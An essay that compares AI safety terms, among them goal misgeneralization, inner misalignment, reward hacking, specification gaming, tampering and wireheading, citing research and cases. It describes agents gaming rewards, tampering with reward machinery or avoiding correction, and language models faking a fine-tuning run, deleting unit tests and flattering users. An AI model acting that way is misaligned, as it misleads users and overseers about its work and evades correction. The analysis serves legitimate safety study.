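When Koch and Langosco published their experiments in 2021, they conceded that nobody can draw a clean line between the two kinds of failure from behaviour alone. They argued that the cases form a spectrum, from systems that stop doing anything sensible to systems that skilfully do the wrong thing, and that the two ends differ enough to deserve separate names. It is more natural to say that their CoinRun agents were good at getting past obstacles and were heading for the end of the level than to say that they lacked the general capability of pursuing coins.

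Shah was less sure that the line between capability and objective was worth drawing, and preferred a less sharp one than Hubinger's. In a comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two. Another reader of Hubinger's definitions raised the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Hubinger's scheme implies that the researcher lacks capability robustness, because the researcher's aims are good and the outcome is terrible. But it is hard to say in what sense the researcher lacks it, since the project succeeded.

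Some evidence suggests that the ends of the spectrum can be told apart. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) applied their comparison of "agents" and "devices" to the paths they had made up on a small grid. The comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path straight to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for the wandering path. However, both paths were extreme examples, and the objection concerns cases in the middle.

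Another of their experiments shows that even a small agent may not have a single objective. The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the actor. The team built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been during training, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Yet in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through it. Neither component had learned "get the coin". The critic had learned something like "get to the wall" and the actor had learned "go right", so an engineer who inferred the agent's objective from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

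This is a reason not to treat the narrow and broad senses of "inner misalignment" as interchangeable. The objective researchers find inside a network can differ from the one they infer from its behaviour, even when neither is the intended one.

### Older names in machine learning

Machine learning researchers already had several terms for systems that do well in training and badly elsewhere, and most of them apply to the east-gate robot.

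*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) describes training problems that don't single out one solution. The robot's training was underspecified because "follow the label" and "go east" earned the same score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) describes models that rely on a cue that works on the usual tests but fails under other conditions. Going east is such a shortcut. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) deals with systems that learn by copying an expert. A system that copies a human driver may learn to brake when a dashboard light is on, even though the light is on because the driver is braking. If the parcel robot had learned by copying staff who always drove east, it might have made the same kind of mistake about why they did so.

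Neither these terms nor "distribution shift" requires the failing system to stay competent. Langosco and colleagues base much of their case for a new name on competence. They call goal misgeneralization a natural category with its own causes and problems.

The claim about causes is the weaker part. Langosco and colleagues themselves attribute the failures in CoinRun and the mazes to underspecification. If training doesn't determine what the reward is for, they write, misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the algorithm's inductive biases happen to favour the intended behaviour. That explanation would apply equally well to a classifier that had learned a shortcut.

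Competence does change the problem, though. A goal lets an observer predict what the system will do in situations nobody has tested. If someone leaves a pallet across the robot's usual corridor, a robot that has memorized a series of turns will get stuck, but one that is heading for the east gate will find a way round. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast, describing goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning but with the emphasis on shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

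An agent's competence can itself cause the distribution shift. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test. While it was clumsy, there were always plenty of trees, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilful, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. Nobody else had changed the environment, and a less capable agent would never have reached the situation in which its goal was wrong.

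The distinction is much harder to draw for systems that only classify. Suppose a program is trained to spot skin cancer on photographs in which doctors had usually inked a ring around the dangerous moles, and it learns to look for ink. Shah and colleagues say that researchers can view such spurious correlations in image classification as goal misgeneralization. But the program's only action is its answer, so it is unclear how pursuing the wrong goal skilfully would differ from lacking the skill of recognising cancer. "Shortcut" already describes this failure as fully as "goal misgeneralization" would. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goals and capabilities are difficult to disentangle in this kind of learning. They can separate them in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding what earns reward.

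Some teaching material mixes the vocabularies. MIT's *Week 3*, an undated course page on inner alignment, lists both mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization as failure modes of inner alignment, and describes the worry as models latching onto shortcuts.

### Has the name led to a remedy of its own?

If goal misgeneralization is a separate kind of failure, we might expect research under that name to produce fixes that don't follow from the older terms. The paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a good test because it offers both a theorem and experiments.

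Ordinary training aims at a high average score. Suppose one training warehouse in a thousand has four gates, with the parcels spread evenly among them, and the best possible score in any warehouse is 1. A robot that always goes east scores 1 in the ordinary warehouses and 0.25 in the rare ones, so its average is only 0.00075 below the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and training that stops within 0.01 of it may produce the east-going robot, even though that robot loses 0.75 in every warehouse with four gates.

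Their first theorem generalizes this. Call a situation "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal loses more than C there on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share in use, and let training stop within ε of the best average score. With scores between 0 and 1,

if α ≤ ε, some policy that training could accept is ideal for the proxy goal in use and loses more than βC on the true goal.

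The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. It doesn't account for inductive bias, so it doesn't predict how often training will produce such a policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against regret instead, which is the difference between the best score possible in a situation θ and the score that the policy π gets there:

regret(π, θ) = best possible score in θ − score of π in θ

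Under the minimax regret criterion, a second program, called the adversary, chooses training situations to make the regret as large as it can, and the policy learns to make this worst-case regret as small as possible. An adversary facing the east-going robot would keep choosing the four-gate warehouse, where the regret is 0.75, so this rare case would become common in training.

Their second theorem says that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also scores within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever mix of the available situations occurs there. A policy that can observe which situation it is in could act optimally in each, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every situation, and so in any mixture of them. The guarantee assumes that designers can train in the distinguishing situations and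 that the reward is correct there. The bound is weaker for a policy that can't fully observe its situation.

The experiments used three maze games in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, looks for cheese that is usually on a dish, or collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tested zero. Ordinary training, which drew mazes from a fixed mixture, produced agents that pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and chest games and about 1 per cent in the dish game. All the regret-based methods generalized correctly in the corner game at 1 per cent. The most flexible adversary, which could edit mazes as well as replay them, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero.

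That last result depended on knowing the best possible score in each maze, which the team computed exactly with a graph algorithm. Few real tasks allow such a computation. When the same adversary had to estimate the best score from what agents had achieved so far, training with it worked less well than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so agents seldom scored well there by luck, and the estimates were biased. When training contained no distinguishing mazes, an adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

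"Goal misgeneralization" covers two different situations in these results. Wherever the share was above zero, the training data contained evidence against the proxy, so underspecification in the strict sense can't be the whole explanation. Training was too imperfect to correct the proxy despite this evidence, and Wentworth wanted "inner alignment" to mean this kind of fault, at least for a system that is itself an optimizer. Training for much longer did make ordinary agents slightly more robust in the dish game. When the share was zero, no amount of further optimization on the same mazes could have penalised the proxy.

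Minimax regret isn't a remedy specific to wrong goals, because the second theorem limits regret from any source, including a robot crashing into shelves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took the training method from work that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, and other researchers had already promoted it as a way to learn faster and make capabilities generalize. The new name was still useful, because it led researchers to try an existing method on a different failure and to measure success on the proxy separately from incompetence.

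Two other pieces of advice do depend on the diagnosis. The first follows from Mikulik's point that more robust capabilities can make matters worse when the goal is wrong. A better floor sensor fixes the robot that hits the shelf, but better navigation makes the other robot more reliable at taking north-bound parcels to the east gate, where they don't belong. The second comes from Shah and colleagues, who suggest methods for detecting models that deceive their developers. Such a model must in some sense represent that its behaviour isn't what people intended, so researchers could look for that representation inside the network or use other models to expose it. A model that has broken down in a new setting has no similar representation to find. The methods would also miss the east-gate robot, since it deceives nobody, and Shah and colleagues warn that a model might learn to deceive these methods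 too.

### A verdict on each pair

The table applies the three-part test for redundancy, comparing each label with "goal misgeneralization".

| Label | Same cases? | Equivalent definitions? | Same remedy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective robustness failure | Nearly all | Nearly; Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task | Yes, outside that condition | Redundant in practice |
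| Inner misalignment, as Shah and colleagues use it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Redundant |
| Inner misalignment, as Hubinger defines it | No; it leaves out learned habits | No; it requires an internal search | Partly | Distinct, with overlap |
| Inner misalignment, as Wentworth first defined it | Only where training included distinguishing situations | No | No; it calls for better optimization | Distinct, with overlap |
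| Distribution shift | No; many shifts do no harm or break the system | No; it names a change, not a failure | Partly | Distinct |
| Underspecification | No | No; it names a condition of training | Partly | Distinct |
| Shortcut learning | Nearly, for classifiers; for agents it is wider | No; it doesn't require competence | Mostly | Redundant for classifiers, broader for agents |
| Causal confusion | Only for some systems that learn by imitation | No | Partly | Distinct, with overlap |

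Shortcut learning is the hardest case to decide. For agents, the extra label is useful to the extent that an observer can tell what the agent is competently trying to bring about, which is easier for a mouse in a maze than for a chatbot.

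## Are wireheading, reward hacking, specification gaming and reward tampering one failure?

The scanning robot fails because its engineers gave it the wrong reward, and this kind of failure has even more names than the east-gate robot's. The names come from sources including experiments on rats, a book on superintelligence and a list of odd bugs. Later writers applied several of them to cases that already had a name.

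### From electrodes to the delusion box

The word "wireheading" comes from the image of a wire running into a brain. In 1954 Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a button. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the rats quickly became addicted to the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. Pleasure normally leads a rat to food and other things it needs, but the current gave the rats pleasure without those things.

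AI researchers borrowed the word for a system that takes over its own reward signal. In 2011 Ring and Orseau described a close relative, the "delusion box". As Hibbard explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), this is a device that an agent may choose to use to change what it observes. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) writes the box as a function that turns one observation into another:

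d: O → O

A robot that earns reward for camera images of a clean floor could set the box to show it clean floors for ever.

Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement learning agent would use the box because it delivers the highest possible reward at every step, while dealing with the real world brings less on average. They reached the same conclusion about agents built to reach a fixed goal and agents built to predict their observations, since the box can produce very predictable observations. Only an agent built to explore the unfamiliar would not consistently choose the box. Hibbard cautions that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

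The electric current in the rat experiments acts directly on the rat's reward, whatever the rat sees, while the delusion box leaves the reward function alone and feeds it false observations. A drug and a virtual-reality headset differ in the same way. "Wireheading" has since been used for both direct stimulation and false observations, which causes problems later.

### How "reward hacking" became the broad term

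In 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI satisfying the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom also applied the term to an AI that short-circuits its own reward pathway, so it already covered both exploiting loopholes and wireheading.

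"Reward hacking" originally had a narrower meaning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter for the term and treats it as another name for wireheading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave it the wider meaning that most people now know, calling it "a generalization of the wireheading problem". In that paper's sense, reward hacking occurs when a designer's objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but perverts its intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes may close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans may make more messes.

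Amodei and colleagues listed several sources of the problem. A sensor may give only a partial view of the goal, as with the robot's eyes. A reward may depend on an abstract concept that a neural network has learned imperfectly, or a complicated program may contain a bug. A measure may track success only until a system optimizes it hard, which economists know as Goodhart's law. For example, a robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. A measure can also reinforce itself, as when an advertising system prints popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular.

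The last source of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues list is that a computer or sensor has to calculate the reward in the physical world, where the agent may be able to reach it. For example, an agent that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. They used "wireheading" only for this case and thought it especially hard to prevent. They worried most about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

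Since 2016, "reward hacking" has covered both exploiting a flawed reward and taking control of the reward signal. These failures need different fixes. Designers need to give the robot with the bleach a better measure of cleaning, but the board-game agent may already have a perfect measure of winning, so its designers need to keep the agent away from the sensor.

### The CoastRunners boat race

The best-known example of these failures comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players score by hitting targets along the route rather than by progressing round the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had expected the score to reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark and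 trained an agent on its score.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

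Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's blog, instead describe the points as a "shaping reward", a small extra reward that designers give along the way to make a hard task easier to learn. By OpenAI's account, nobody had added such a reward, and the agent trained on the game's own score. The difference affects the fix, because designers can write shaping rewards in a mathematical form, called potential-based, that leaves the best policy unchanged. That form doesn't help if the score never measured finishing the race.

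OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people judge its episodes, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer what racing games usually reward. These proposals all change where the reward comes from. The agent never interfered with the score counter, so none of the proposals protects it.

### A list of loopholes

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues cited the boat race as their example of "reward gaming". They built small test worlds, each with a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures what people want. They classed problems as specification problems if the two functions differ, as in reward gaming, and as robustness problems if the functions are the same, as in coping with a distribution shift. This distinction is close to the one between the scanning robot and the east-gate robot.

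The term "specification gaming" became popular through a collection of examples. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) combined several scattered lists into one and invited readers to send in more. The collection treats reward hacking as one instance of specification gaming, alongside evolutionary algorithms that exploit the "fitness function" they use to select candidates. Krakovna acknowledges that the category is "somewhat vague" and includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor.

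By 2020 the list had about 60 entries. Krakovna and colleagues now defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, people judged by eye whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. A third robot, meant to learn to walk, exploited a bug in its simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

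Whether such a trick is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. In its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that startled human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move at one end of a spectrum and the flipped block at the other, and said they had no objective way to tell the two kinds of trick apart.

They also used "specification" in a broad sense that includes the choice of training environment. The east-gate robot still falls outside the definition, even though it trained in a warehouse with one open gate, because taking a north-bound parcel to the east gate doesn't satisfy its literal objective.

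### Corruption and tampering

Everitt and Krakovna's 2017 paper put the boat race, faulty sensors and wireheading into one mathematical model. Each state s of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The observed reward and the true reward agree for most of the boat race, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The same equation describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. It also describes a more capable robot that hijacks its reward signal.

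The paper also proved that if an agent has no idea which rewards are corrupt, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The house robot, for example, gets a high reward in the shower, but it can't tell whether that reward or the one for baking cakes is faulty. For every world it could be in, there is another with the same observed rewards but the true rewards reversed, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. The robot needs outside information, such as a set of states where the designers have made sure that the rewards are right. Everitt and colleagues assumed that such states exist for all their positive results.

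In 2019 Everitt, Hutter, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar separated reward tampering from gaming of a reward function, two failures that the earlier model had combined. They defined reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and divided it into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent alters the program that calculates the reward, the program's output, or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent feeds that program false information, as a delusion box does.

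However, they don't keep gaming and tampering entirely separate, since later in the same paper they call input tampering a variety of gaming. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. This is tampering because the car has corrupted the information its reward depends on, but it is also gaming because the car meets the literal terms of a reward for appearing to arrive.

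With all the labels in place, the boat race sorts as follows.

| Label | Does the boat race fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | No | The agent never touches the score counter or its own view of the game |
| Perverse instantiation | Yes | It meets the stated criterion against its designers' intentions |
| Reward hacking, 2005 sense | No | This sense means wireheading |
| Reward hacking, 2016 sense | Yes | The score has an easy solution that its designers didn't want |
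| Reward gaming | Yes | The visible score and the hidden aim differ |
| Specification gaming | Yes | It satisfies the letter of the objective |
| Reward corruption | Yes | In the lagoon, the observed reward exceeds the true one |
| Reward tampering | No | The score is an accurate count of the targets hit |

### A formal definition of "hackable"

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they believed was the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the true return of a policy π, meaning the total true reward it can expect, and J₂(π) for its proxy return. The true reward and the proxy are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

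J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

In this example, the warehouse robot's true return is the number of parcels it delivers in an hour. As before, a delivery takes a minute and each extra scan takes two seconds. The table gives invented returns for three policies under two proxies.

| Policy | True return: parcels delivered | Proxy A: scans | Proxy B: one point if at least 50 parcels arrive |
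|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, scanning each parcel once | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Deliver, scanning each parcel twice | 58 | 116 | 1 |
| Stand at the scanner | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |

Proxy A is hackable because changing from single to double scanning raises it from 60 to 116 but reduces deliveries by two. Proxy B is cruder, since it doesn't distinguish 60 deliveries from 58, but it is unhackable among these three policies because no change from one to another raises it while reducing deliveries.

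Proxy B becomes hackable once the robot may mix its policies at random. Suppose the robot delivers with single scans in 98 hours out of 100 and stands at the scanner in the other two. It then averages 58.8 parcels and 0.98 points an hour. If it switches to double scanning, its points rise to 1 an hour, but its deliveries fall to 58.

Skalse and colleagues proved that proxy rewards are usually hackable. If the set of policies is rich enough, for example if it contains every policy that chooses its actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their second theorem, which says that a finite set of policies always has some useful unhackable proxy, apart from a degenerate case.

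"Hackable" describes a pair of reward functions, and an agent may never find the change of policy that would exploit them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) instead defines reward hacking as something a policy does. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. If the warehouse's staff used to deliver 40 parcels an hour, the robot that stands at the scanner is reward hacking because it delivers fewer than that, but the robot that scans everything twice isn't, because it still delivers 58. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from 2022. It is also more useful to an operator, since almost every real proxy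 is hackable in the strict sense.

The 2022 paper's title also varies. The NeurIPS conference lists it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the abstract on that page introduces a definition of "reward hacking". The PDF has "Reward Hacking" in its title, but one of its figures labels a proxy "gameable". "Gaming" and "hacking" plainly mean the same thing here.

Neither definition specifies whether the fault is in the reward rule or in the computer that applies it. A robot could leave the parcels alone and alter the counting program to report 1,800 scans an hour. Its true return would be 0 and its proxy return 1,800, the same as for the robot that stands at the scanner. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. An engineer who has only the returns can't tell whether to rewrite the rule or secure the computer.

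### Four places to interfere

*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short forum post on alignment, separates cases by which part of the machinery the agent exploits. The table applies this distinction to the warehouse. In the last three rows, the engineers have already corrected the rule to give one point per parcel delivered to the right gate.

| What the robot does | Name in the post | What is at fault |
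|---|---|---|
| Holds one parcel in front of the scanner all day | Specification gaming or reward hacking | The rule |
| Shows the scanner a sheet of copied labels | Reward function input tampering | The information that reaches the rule |
| Edits the program so that each delivery counts 100 times | Reward function tampering | The program that applies the rule |
| Overwrites the number on its way to the training algorithm | Wireheading | The signal that leaves the program |

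Only the first of these can happen when the reward function receives perfect information about the world and the agent cannot access the machinery that produces its reward. Input tampering becomes possible once the reward function relies on imperfect sensors. The last two also require the machinery to be part of the world that the agent acts on. Some versions of Super Mario meet that condition by accident, because a player can run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this to set its own score.

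This post uses "wireheading" in a narrow sense that few other writers share. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues uses the word for altering either the program or its output. Amodei and colleagues also include altering the sensor that counts the score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as tampering with the observation channel, which the post calls input tampering. A reader who sees the word without a definition can't tell which of the last three rows the writer means.

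### Which repair fixes which fault

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, but divides cases by whether the reward or the training environment needs fixing. If the score itself is flawed, designers should change what they reward. If the score is reasonable but the simulator has a bug, as with the robot that slid along on hooked legs, they should fix the simulator. The paper describes this division as fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

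For an agent that could rewrite its reward function, Everitt and colleagues recommend an idea that they credit to Schmidhuber (2007). Write S_t for the state of the world at time t and Θ_t for the reward function in force then. An ordinary agent plans at time k to maximize

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

which it can increase by changing Θ_t. The alternative is to judge every future state by the reward function in force now:

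Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

If an agent judges plans by its current reward function, replacing that function later doesn't make a plan look better to it, just as most people wouldn't take a pill that made them enjoy losing their savings.

One test case for reward tampering is a grid world in which the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects it, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent does best by changing the reward function so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collecting everything. An agent that evaluates its plans with the current reward function won't do this, but if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that ignores this effect when planning doesn't avoid the user,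 so its reward function is corrected and it collects diamonds. A fix for tampering can therefore leave a wrong reward function in place unless the designers choose the version carefully.

Input tampering has a different fix, which Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard. The designers calculate the reward from the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of its raw observations. In a second grid world, the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Its estimate of where the real diamonds are can remain accurate, so the pictures bring it no reward. This works only if the reward function interprets the estimate correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to game the reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

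In the comments on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one reader would merge everything except gaming because one remedy covers it all. The remedy is an agent that uses a model to predict the results of its plans and judges them by its current values. Such an agent would see that breaking its camera leaves more rubbish on the floor. Another commenter replied that this depends on what the agent currently values, which might include the tampering itself. A later comment proposes something close to Hibbard's remedy, in which the reward depends on variables inside the agent's model. Everitt and colleagues also show that designers can combine the two remedies in one agent. Their argument relies on causal diagrams and stated assumptions, and they left practical algorithms and tests for later.

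Neither repair helps the scanning robot. Even if it evaluates every plan by its current reward function and has the exact location of each parcel, it will still stand at the scanner because the function rewards that. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward.

Skalse and colleagues call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". If the state of the world records every effect of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalize it, and tampering would be a way of gaming an incomplete reward function. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the original reward function can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing an agent for planning the replacement, which might work, but only if designers can inspect the agent's plans. Designers therefore still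 need different measures against gaming and tampering, even though the boundary between them is blurred in theory.

### Synonyms and subtypes

For agents that learn from a reward, "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" in its 2016 sense are synonyms. They cover the same cases, and people propose the same remedies under either name. "Perverse instantiation" is an older name for the same idea. Outside reinforcement learning, "specification gaming" is the broader term because it also covers systems that don't learn from a reward, such as evolutionary algorithms. For language models that cheat, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for cheating during training and "specification gaming" for cheating when the model is in use.

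Reward tampering is a subtype of reward hacking, and wireheading, in all its senses, is a subtype of reward tampering. "Reward gaming" means either all reward hacking, as in the NeurIPS listing, or only the kind that involves no tampering, as Leike and colleagues used it in 2018. "Reward corruption" is slightly broader than the other terms because it also covers sensor failures that the agent doesn't exploit.

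Recent papers still mix these levels. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming", then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), sorts cases by what the system exploits and puts tampering with the tools, tests and logs around a model in a separate class. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls gaming and tampering "related but distinct".

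The distinction between gaming and tampering is worth keeping because engineers should respond to gaming by rewriting the reward and to tampering by protecting it. Within tampering, false inputs and an altered reward function also need different repairs. Whether an agent edits the reward program or overwrites its output matters much less, since judging plans by the current reward function removes the incentive for both.

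## What does reward hacking mean when a language model cheats on a task?

The looping boat in CoastRunners exploited the reward it trained on. Since late 2024, researchers have also applied the term "reward hacking" to language models that have finished training. A user or tester describes a task in the prompt, and the model finds a way to look successful without doing the task. Nobody changes the model's parameters afterwards, so there is no reward in the ordinary sense, and it isn't obvious what the model has hacked.

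### METR's tests and the footnote

In June 2025 METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, reported that leading models cheated on its tests, and it called this cheating "reward hacking". *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, describes a case from METR's tests of OpenAI's model o1-preview. The testers asked the model to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) without changing what the script did. After failing a few times, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's parameters, to imitate the effect of training.

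*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper about cheating on cybersecurity tests, gives METR's 2025 cheating rates as 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30 per cent on research engineering tasks. Because these rates differ so much, a single figure for how often models cheat would not be very informative.

A comment under *Confusion around the term reward hacking* includes METR's footnote about the name. METR followed common usage in calling any cheating "reward hacking", but conceded that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. It took the cheating as evidence that the models had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and then did the same on similar tests. This explanation depends on what happened in training, but METR had observed only the models' behaviour. The post's writer replied that this was one plausible cause among several.

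### Which specification did the model game?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objects to calling such cases either reward hacking or specification gaming. The looping boat did score highly on the points it was trained on. But suppose a user asks o3, another OpenAI model, to debug some code, and o3 deletes a unit test, a small program that checks whether part of the code works. Byrnes asks under what objective that result scores highly. The user didn't want cheating, and deleting a test isn't debugging even on the most literal reading. If the user had added "Don't cheat" and o3 had cheated anyway, it would have done the opposite of its specification.

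In a one-week project that BlueDot Impact published, a participant ran o3 ten times on one of METR's research engineering tasks, and it cheated every time. Telling o3 that it had to train a model and couldn't copy the reference model made no difference. After the participant added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three of ten runs. The samples are small, and another language model judged which runs involved cheating.

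A researcher who replied to Byrnes pointed out that usage had already widened, since Krakovna's well-known list of specification gaming examples includes the o1-preview case, which came from an evaluation. He also argued that the wider usage makes sense, because with older systems the goal was in the designers' heads and the reward was the proxy for it, while in an evaluation the goal is in the prompt and the scoring program is the proxy. If you built a test environment for a friend and a model scored highly there by an unwanted route, it would be strange to have to ask whether your friend had used the scores for training before you could name what the model did.

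On this view, adding "Don't cheat" to the prompt changes the goal but not the proxy, so a model can both disobey the prompt and game the scoring program. This answers Byrnes's objection for METR's tests, but not for ordinary use, where there may be no scoring program. The same researcher accepted that a model isn't gaming a specification if it edits tests without fooling its user.

### Flawed rewards and task gaming

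*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes two names. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" means that a model earns high reward in training through behaviour its developers would have preferred not to reward. To diagnose it, you need to know the model, the reward function it was trained on, and the reward its developers intended. The boat race and the scanning robot are both examples. "Task gaming" means that a model takes shortcuts on a task set in the prompt, regardless of how it was trained.

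In one example of task gaming, a user asks a model for a haiku about nature and says the score will depend on the syllable structure and the number of nature words. The model writes "tree" five times as the first line and "leaf" five times as the last. Anyone can see that the model has gamed the scoring rule in the prompt without knowing how its developers trained it.

Each of the two sometimes occurs alone, but they often occur together. For example, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that worked only for particular test cases at least partly because training had rewarded it for doing so.

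A flawed reward can lead a model to flatter users even when it isn't cheating on a task. In 2025 OpenAI released an update of its model GPT-4o that flattered users, and its chief executive admitted the company had "missed the mark". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a former employee who noticed that OpenAI had, for the first time, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a reward favours compliments if people click thumbs-up for them. A less serious case is a model that overuses the word "genuinely" because the people or programs rating its answers gave slightly too high a score to those containing it.

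Researchers have produced task gaming by training models on documents about reward hacking, and by training them with labels that correctly marked every outcome. A sound reward might also teach a model to keep trying until it succeeds, so that it persists on tasks it cannot do honestly, though this is still speculation. The resulting cheating would be goal misgeneralization, like the east-gate robot's failure, even though people call it reward hacking.

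| Case | Did training reward the unwanted behaviour? | Did the model cheat on a task in its prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes | No, it had no prompt |
| Flattery learned from users' ratings | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code for particular tests | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Yes |
| Model that trained on documents about reward hacking | Not necessarily | Yes |
| o3 on METR's tests | METR thought so, but its tests can't show it | Yes |

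The boundary is not completely firm. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* counts flattery by models in use as specification gaming, presumably because the user's approval acts as a kind of score.

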